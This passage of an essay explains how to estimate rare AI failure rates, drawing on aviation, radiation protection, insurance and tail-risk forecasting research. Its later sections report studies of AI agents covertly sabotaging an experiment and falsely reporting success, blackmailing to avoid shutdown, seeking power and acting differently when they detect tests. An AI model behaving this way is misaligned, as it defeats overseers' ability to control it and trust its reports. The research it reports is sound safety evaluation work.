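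The third step is a shortcut, because a manufacturer would have to analyse every system on the aircraft together to check the 10⁻⁷ total directly. Regulators instead assigned each fault a share of the total in advance. EASA's guidance describes the figure of about 100 as arbitrary.

Less severe faults may be more common. The limits below are averages per flight hour.

| Severity of the fault | Typical effect on passengers | Highest probability allowed |
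|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

Each limit is a hundredth of the one above it. If each category were also a hundred times as bad as the one before, the expected harm per hour at the limit would be the same in every row. Neither regulator claims this, but the table does trade off rate against severity.

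This derivation limits the total risk per flight hour across all causes, but not the total across all flights. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours during their service lives. A single catastrophic fault at the limit would cause 0.1 accidents on average, and 100 such faults would cause ten. If the type flew a billion hours, the 100 faults would cause 100 accidents, and the design would still meet the numerical limit. The written definition is stricter for large fleets. The FAA calls a fault "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the operational life of all aircraft of the type. A single fault at the numerical limit fits that definition much better over 100 million hours, when it has a 10% chance of happening, than over a billion, when the chance is 63%.

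Aviation mostly limits the accident rate, which makes sense if more flying brings proportionally more benefit. Capping the total harm from an AI system also requires accounting for how much the system is used. In mid-2025, ChatGPT was handling nearly a trillion messages a year. Suppose people would tolerate 1,000 serious incidents a year from a system of that size, with a tenth of them allotted to the model's own misaligned behaviour and divided equally among 100 kinds of it. Each kind could then occur once a year, or about once in a trillion messages, which is a millionth of the one-in-a-million rate used so far. All three inputs are made up, so the calculation is only an illustration. Aviation had accident records for the first two.

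### What the number leaves out

To approve an aircraft, the FAA requires more than a calculated fault probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It rejects the calculation if experience suggests that the fault can happen, and it says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. Nobody can test such a low probability directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate how likely several parts are to fail together, and the result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent.

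If a function has two backup channels, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for such causes, including fires, bird strikes, burst tyres, and mistakes in design or maintenance that affect both channels. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another needs a similar investigation, because the checker may miss the failures that the first copy is prone to.

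European and US aviation regulators also say that no single failure should cause a catastrophe. EASA tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as a failure it agrees is too physically implausible to ever happen. An AI agent that can wipe a company's records with one mistaken command would break this principle even if it made the mistake once in a trillion tasks.

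Another requirement covers hidden faults, which can make one aircraft far more dangerous than the average suggests. For example, a fault might be present but unnoticed on one flight in 100,000, and on those flights a further failure with a probability of one in 10,000 per hour would bring the aircraft down. The average is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the design meets the main limit. It still fails the European rule, which limits the chance of catastrophe to about one in 100,000 per hour on a flight that already has the hidden fault. Under a similar rule for AI, a model that behaves well on average would fail if it misbehaved one time in ten on a rare subject.

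Aviation regulators largely don't rely on probabilities for complex software. The FAA says that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems, and instead accepts *development assurance*, a planned process for finding errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system, with more rigour where an error could do more damage. Misbehaviour that a model learned in training is more like a design error than a worn-out part. The numerical limit, which is the most quoted part of the aviation rules, may therefore be the part that applies least to AI.

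### Fifty deaths from a microsievert

The *sievert* is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for how much damage different kinds of radiation do to different parts of the body. A microsievert, a millionth of a sievert, is roughly what people receive from natural sources in a few hours. Suppose an accident gives one extra microsievert to each of a billion people.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national rules, assumes that at low doses the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose, so even the smallest dose adds some risk. This is called the *linear no-threshold model*. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, or about one in 20 million per microsievert.

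Adding up everyone's dose gives the *collective dose*, measured in person-sieverts:

10⁹ people × 10⁻⁶ sieverts = 1,000 person-sieverts

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 deaths

Applied to radiation, the expected-harm argument means calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The International Commission on Radiological Protection writes that this calculation "is not reasonable and should be avoided".

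The ICRP's main reason is that the risk at such doses is extrapolated. The 5% figure is based mostly on data from people who received much larger doses, especially survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The commission halves the cancer risk per unit of dose when it extrapolates from high doses to low ones, and calls this a broad judgement. Below about 100 millisieverts the human evidence becomes uncertain, and one microsievert is 100,000 times smaller than that. The ICRP considers it plausible and prudent to assume that risk is proportional to dose, but doubts that anyone will find evidence that clearly confirms it. It mentions a 2005 report by the French Academies, which argued for a practical threshold below which radiation would cause no cancer.

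No one could check the estimate of 50 deaths by counting, either. If about a fifth of the billion people would die of cancer anyway, chance alone would make that total of 200 million deaths vary by about 13,000 up or down, even if each death were independent. The ICRP also complains that people tend to drop the caveats when they quote such estimates.

Collective dose is still useful for comparing options. Suppose a nuclear plant can do a repair by giving 20 workers five millisieverts each or ten workers six millisieverts each. The collective doses are 0.1 and 0.06 person-sieverts, so the second method is better. This is true whether the real risk is 1% or 10% per sievert, because an error in the risk changes both methods' estimated harm by the same factor. The estimated number of deaths, however, would be ten times higher at 10% than at 1%. ICRP (2021) still calls collective dose a valuable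 tool for choosing protective measures, for the public as well as for workers.

Even for comparisons, the ICRP asks assessors to state the range of doses and the period. When individual doses differ enormously, it recommends dividing people into groups and assessing each group separately. It also says that if the collective dose is less than one divided by the risk per sievert, which here is 20 person-sieverts, assessors should note that the most likely number of extra cases is zero. The accident above, at 1,000 person-sieverts, is well over that threshold.

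Uncertainty about the 50 deaths is arguably no reason to act as if there were none. Someone who gives the threshold and linear models equal chances should expect 25 deaths. A harm can also be real without being detectable, as Parfit's harmless torturers show. And ignoring each trivial dose separately runs into the division problem with de minimis thresholds, since a thousand one-microsievert sources add up to a millisievert. These objections seem right as far as they go, but the ICRP doesn't claim that the true number is zero. Its warning is more persuasive as advice about what to publish, because "50 deaths" sounds like a forecast but comes from multiplying a guess about biology by a billion.

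### Whether the warning applies to AI

The warning hardly applies when a developer can count the failures. If the logs of a billion sessions show that an AI agent deleted somebody's database 1,000 times, the developer doesn't have to extrapolate, as radiation protection does from higher doses. Each failure happened to a particular person, who can often say what they lost.

The warning applies much better to harms that come in degrees. Suppose an experiment finds that a heavily biased chatbot changes the investment decisions of 5% of its users. Someone might assume that a bias a thousand times weaker changes the decisions of 0.005% of users, multiply by a billion users and conclude that it has misled 50,000 people. This calculation has the same weakness as the radiation one, because people might ignore a very slight bias altogether or be surprisingly sensitive to it.

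Failure rates can also be extrapolations. A developer may provoke misbehaviour with artificially difficult prompts and then estimate how often it would occur in ordinary conversations. Multiplying that estimate by a billion also multiplies its error. The ICRP's complaint about lost caveats applies here too, because a claim like "The model will sabotage 1,000 users" is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

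Rare AI failures are closer to what the ICRP calls *potential exposures*, which are unplanned but foreseeable, such as an accident with a radiation source. The commission tells designers and users to estimate how likely these are and to add safeguards in proportion. A planned use of radiation must do more good than harm, and those responsible should keep the number of people exposed, and their doses, as low as reasonably achievable. Outside medical treatment, nobody's total dose from planned uses may exceed a fixed limit, however large the benefit to others. An AI company could likewise combine a total for expected harm with limits on the risk to each person, and would then have to notice if a small group of customers bore most of the risk.

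### Frequency and severity

Insurers usually estimate how many claims they will receive (the frequency) separately from how large each claim will be (the severity). If K is the number of claims and X the size of one, the expected total is

E(K) × E(X)

where E means the average. With K averaging N × p and X averaging s, this is the expected harm from the AI argument. An insurer also needs to know how far the total might stray from the average. If claim sizes don't depend on one another or on the number of claims, the variance of the total is

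E(K) × Var(X) + Var(K) × E(X)²

The first term comes from differences in size and the second from uncertainty about the number.

In an earlier example, 999 failures out of a thousand cost $100 each and one cost $10 million, so the expected annual total is about $10.1 million. If claims arrive independently, the standard deviation of that total is about $10 million, almost entirely because claims vary so much in size. In 37% of years no large claim arrives, and the insurer pays only about $100,000. An insurer that based its prices on a few such years would charge about 1% of what it needs.

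Correlation mainly affects the second term. For N interactions with a failure probability of p, each interaction contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures. Each interaction can also be paired with N − 1 others, and if ρ is the correlation within a pair, each pairing adds ρ × p × (1 − p). The total is the formula given earlier:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

For a billion interactions with a failure rate of one in a million and a correlation of ρ = 10⁻⁴, the term in square brackets is about 100,000. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but the standard deviation rises from about 32 to about 10,000.

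The number of failures can't be negative, so a standard deviation ten times the average means most years are well below average and a few are far above it. One way to get roughly this correlation is a 1% chance of a flaw that causes 100,000 failures. Suppose each failure costs $10,000. The expected cost is $10 million a year, the same as if the failures were independent. But an insurer that wants to be 99.5% sure of paying every claim needs about $10.8 million if the failures are independent and about $1 billion if they come from the flaw. If investors want 8% a year for tying up the billion, that alone costs $80 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

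Insurers normally deal with unpredictable losses by insuring many customers. This works badly if the customers all use the same AI model. If all customers are equally risky and the yearly losses of any two have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer never falls below half that of a single customer's loss, no matter how many sign up.

### Insurers' retreat from AI losses

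*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the US think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most existing policies were written before generative AI became common and do not mention it, so people generally agree that they cover it. In late 2025 the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to a news report that CSIS cites.

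Many of the filings use templates from ISO, a company that writes standard policy language for American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these templates. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns injury and damage from a business's products and completed work.

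A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not oblige it to. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected many insurers to use theirs, but thought the extent might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force. It found no replacement cover among "admitted" products, those from state-licensed insurers.

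Some insurers are covering AI risks explicitly instead of excluding them. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But such specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes a similar shift among some British insurers, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

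Insurers openly worry about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure hits many clients at once. An insurer with that policy will cover scattered failures but not those caused by a shared flaw, even if both have the same expected cost.

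The exclusions are much weaker evidence about how often AI systems misbehave. A Lloyd's Market Association survey found that insurers' answers about AI were based mostly on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. An insurer that can't tell whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion may refuse cover even when the true rate is low. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic problem, and proposes a national database of AI incidents so that insurers could estimate their frequency and severity.

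CSIS also argues that AI losses have no stable average size. It cites a payment of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup using deepfakes, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes all four to AI systems confidently generating false content, which does not describe the copyright case well. The Arup case was a fraud committed by people, and the Google figure is the amount the plaintiff asked for. None of the four is a clear case of a model acting against the wishes of both its developer and its user. The huge range is a problem for anyone insuring "AI" as a single category, but it is weak evidence of how severe misaligned behaviour would be.

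Governments have sometimes intervened when private insurers would not cover losses that occur together. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so for nuclear power, and a 2002 law did so for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. CSIS proposes preparing a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses, though it notes that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors at known sites. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, partly because insurers would then examine how safe the companies are.

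### One large accident or many small ones

Safety engineers often use a *frequency-number curve* to show how losses cluster. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the height of the curve shows how often accidents kill at least that many people. A chemical plant's curve might show an accident with at least one death every 100 years and one with at least ten deaths every 10,000 years. Adding up the heights at one, two, three and more deaths gives the expected number of deaths per year. Two plants can therefore have the same expected number of deaths but very different curves.

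The table does the same for failures instead of deaths, showing how many accidents of each size to expect from the three lotteries over a billion interactions. An accident here means all the failures with one cause, so a thousand independent failures count as a thousand accidents.

| Size of accident | Independent failures | Shared flaw | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
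| At least 1,000 failures | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| At least 1 billion failures | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |

Regulators can draw a limit across such a graph and ask that the curve stay below it. The dispute is about how steep the limit should be. One option is to let the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the size of the accident, for example

1,000 ÷ x

where x is the number of failures. All three lotteries just meet this limit. It permits 1,000 accidents with a single failure, one chance in a thousand of an accident with a million failures and one chance in a million of an accident with a billion.

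A steeper limit gives large accidents extra weight. A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals sets a limit that falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people has to be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten. If the limit for AI failures were 1,000 ÷ x², independent failures would still meet it. The shared flaw would exceed it by a factor of a million, and total failure by a factor of a billion.

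People who favour the steeper limit point out that a large accident can do damage that many small ones would not, such as overwhelming hospitals, destroying a whole town or making people abandon a useful technology. The argument against it is that each victim loses just as much in a small accident as in a large one. Suppose a government can prevent either two single deaths a year or an accident that would kill 100 people once a century. If it scores each accident by the square of its deaths, the large accident scores 100² ÷ 100 = 100 a year and the single deaths score two. The government would therefore prevent the large accident, and about 100 more people would die over the century than if it had prevented the single deaths.

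It is better to include the additional damage in the estimate of severity. If the large accident would also close a hospital, one can estimate how many patients the closure would harm, and that harm may be far less than the squared formula implies. For AI, this correction could raise or lower the estimate. If a million files were corrupted on the same morning, companies might have nobody available to restore them. But people would notice quickly, and the developer could stop the damage by withdrawing one model, whereas a thousand unrelated failures might each need a separate investigation.

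## Tests that estimate rare behaviour from small samples

Insurers can wait for claims to learn how often AI systems fail, but a developer wants an estimate before release. Running the system and counting failures takes an enormous number of trials when the behaviour is rare, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate from far fewer.

### What a clean test shows

At a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is again (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

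(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below three in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million such trials, and one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

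Measuring a rate takes even more trials than showing that it is low. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, or 10% of the rate, takes about ten million trials. About 100 of these would fail. For a rate of one in a million, the same relative precision takes 100 million trials.

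Software engineers had run into this limit by 1993, when Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees n trials without a failure should give the next n only about an even chance of being failure-free. By the same reasoning, after a million failure-free trials, the chance that the next billion will be failure-free is about one in 1,000.

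A chatbot is much quicker to test than an aircraft. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent three billion messages about every 27 hours. But at this scale, another AI model usually has to decide which replies count as failures. If this grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a test of three million replies produces about 300 false alarms. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the same test would contain only about three real failures. If the grader also misses half of the real failures, a test of n replies that finds no failures supports only a rate below 6 ÷ n. The trials also have to differ enough from one another, since a developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from the question itself.

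### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Counting failures ignores how likely each prompt was to cause one. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a forecasting method that uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. The expected number of failures in real use is the sum of the elicitation probabilities of all the prompts that people send.

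The researchers forecast three measures of risk for n prompts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Measures of risk can differ a lot for the same set of prompts. If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.1% and no prompt reaches the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt elicits the behaviour, is 63%.

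To make a forecast from m test prompts, Jones and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p). This stretches out the scale, so that the score can rise without limit while p stays below 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of the test prompts scored at least as high as each. For the highest score, this is about one in m.
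4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

A test of 1,000 prompts could supply the first two rows of this table. If the line passes through those rows, the other rows are forecasts.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | one in a million |
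| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 18% |

With this line, making the prompts ten times rarer replaces the probability of failure with its square root. A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failures, yet the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is nearly one in five.

The straight line is an assumption. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, the highest values in large samples often follow one of three patterns. The line is right for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect that pattern here, by analogy with how language models improve during training, and then check whether the line works.

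Most of their checks concerned misuse. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics, designed to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information from four versions of Claude. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies.

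Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned choices. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself to other computers, with up to 100,000 different instructions telling it what kind of assistant it was. In one example, a government agency asks whether the model would prefer to analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, and choosing to create them counts as seeking power.

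The researchers compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts' scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's forecasts were off, calculated from the average errors the researchers report on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
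|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line is clearly the better method, but its average error of 47-fold is large. Over all settings, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten. For the average error to be 47-fold, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made little absolute difference. The 86% figure in Anthropic's summary is the share within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

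For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. On the individual multiple-choice questions, it did so about 24% of the time.

The results for misaligned choices look the best, but these choices are also the furthest from real misbehaviour. Preferring to write new policies rather than analyse old ones, for example, is not the same as seizing power. A developer would most want a forecast when the test has found no instructions that make the misaligned answer the more likely one, but in those cases the average error in the worst probability rose from 5 to 14 percentage points.

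The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A day of ChatGPT traffic is more than two million times as large as a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger scales, but they did not have the resources to check. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as before it.

### The same average, a different problem

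Elicitation probabilities can distinguish between systems with the same average failure rate. Suppose two systems each fail five times per million prompts on average. The first fails half the time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest, while the second has a five-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt.

| | A few prompts fail half the time | Every prompt fails very rarely |
|---|---|---|
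| Expected failures in a billion prompts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that the same prompt fails again | 50% | 0.0005% |
| Chance of seeing a failure in one million different prompts, one reply each | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 different prompts, 1,000 replies each | 1% | 99.3% |

Both tests in the table use a million replies, but the one with only 1,000 prompts will probably miss the first system's problem. It has a 1% chance of including a bad prompt, and if it does, about 500 of its replies would be failures.

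To fix the first system, somebody has to find out what the bad prompts have in common. The developer can then retrain the model on them, or block them in the meantime. Filtering prompts is useless for the second system, because no prompt is much worse than another. The developer instead has to catch bad replies or limit what the model can do. Asking the same question three times and taking a majority vote would cut the second system's failure rate to less than one in ten billion if the replies are independent. It would not help the first system, because a bad prompt would still fail half the time.

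Kim and colleagues found that real errors can be very concentrated. They tested three language models on simple maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from versions with the fraction 2/7. A single value accounted for 86% of another model's errors on a different problem, and for 81% of the third's. Majority voting made the errors more concentrated because it removed random slips and left systematic ones. The study covered arithmetic mistakes rather than misaligned behaviour, and it excluded problems on which a model made too few errors to analyse. But its results are a good reason not to assume that rare failures are spread evenly across inputs.

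### Searching where failures are likely

A tester who has some idea which kinds of prompt cause failures can test those more often and correct for it afterwards. If a test includes a risky kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on such a prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called *importance sampling*, gives the right answer on average as long as the test includes every kind of prompt that can cause a failure.

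Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rare failure rates on very small models. They picked single words or word fragments that a model would produce for only one random input in 100,000 to one in a billion, and measured the true rates with about four billion trials. They gave each estimation method only about 65,000 trials. Importance sampling did best. A second approach extrapolates from the model's internal numbers without looking for an actual failure. It did worse than importance sampling but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling tends to fail when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

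Later researchers have applied the idea to more realistic behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

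Angell and colleagues avoid taking 10,000 samples by adjusting the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. They then weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model is 500 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/500. The results matched those of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method can also estimate the chance of any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly estimated the chance of one fixed sentence. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for commercial systems.

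The estimates were extremely sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from the worst rewording by a factor of 300 million. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk on requests they had held back, but this was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the held-back set and the set used to make the prediction.

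Another technique estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose that 10% of prompts get a reply of more than 1,000 words. Among prompts like those, 10% get more than 3,000 words, and among prompts like that second group, 10% get more than 10,000. The chance of a reply of more than 10,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, but each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models write far too much or repeat themselves, with as few as 200 trials. Because the method needs only a model's replies, it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

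The difficulty is deciding which prompts "10% of prompts" refers to. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words, and the results change substantially with the procedure. They warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Multiplying one of these probabilities by a billion real conversations would mix up two populations of prompts.

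### When the test leaves something out

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) makes the main criticism of forecasting from the highest scores. It divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few test prompts, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second arises if the true relationship curves away from the line, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third and most worrying arises if real use includes a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test missed, which makes the forecast too low.

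In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks designed to make it fail. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while 891 prompts after release have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If ordinary prompts carry no information about how the model responds to attacks, no way of fitting a line to the 44 scores can make up for the missing attacks.

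The forecasts also failed on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled as toxic in a public collection of chats and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only about a third of the time, but they generated all the prompts for each topic by giving one model one set of instructions, so those prompts were probably more alike than the ones real users write.

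Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecasts of their behaviour are accurate. In the password example, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. But when they left out a safeguard in the training, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Training a model only to be predictable may therefore make it fail more often.

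### Why stress-test rates do not scale

Developers often build situations in which they expect a model to misbehave, rather than sampling ordinary use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents in fictional workplaces. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. Gemini secretly replaced the files needed for the experiment with zeros and reported success. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

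Multiplying that 55% by a billion real tasks would predict 550 million acts of sabotage, which is absurd. The rate in real use is

f × c

where f is the share of real tasks that contain such a situation and c is the chance that the model misbehaves when they do. The experiment estimates only c. If one real task in 10,000 were like this, a billion tasks would contain about 55,000 acts of sabotage. If it were one in a billion, they would probably contain one or none. Nothing in the experiment favours either value of f.

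Even c is uncertain, since with 20 runs the 95% interval around 55% goes from about 34% to 74%. Ten of the other models showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each, but for any one of them this rules out only rates above about 14%.

The rate also depends on how researchers find these scenarios. Lynch and colleagues looked for interesting failures and kept revising the scenarios, testing the sabotage one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The result is closer to a worst-query risk than to an average. Other models might do as badly in a version tuned to them. In another scenario, Opus 4.5 leaked confidential safety results more often in early versions that had a more active human colleague. The researchers warn against using their rates to rank models.

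A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the group of tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to explain much of this difference. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but in alignment tests GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

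A stress test can look too reassuring if the model recognises it as a test. In an earlier Anthropic scenario, a model could blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, it did so about 7% of the time. Recognition could also raise the rate of misbehaviour if a model treats the scenario as fiction and plays along. Gemini's output raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show an effect either way.

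So a stress-test rate can be too high or too low, and nobody knows by how much. The test is useful because it shows that a model is capable of a behaviour and what tends to trigger it. A developer can then look for similar situations in real use to begin to estimate f.

Williams and colleagues get closer to real use by having a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The new model classifies these simulations as tests about as rarely as it does real conversations. The method helps forecast ordinary failures, though its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The rule of three still applies. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

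### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose that a developer does run three billion clean trials and reports a failure rate below one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the failure and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

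where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

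One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Some errors appear only at large scale. A search routine in the standard Java software libraries had a bug that nobody found for nine years, because it affected only very large lists.

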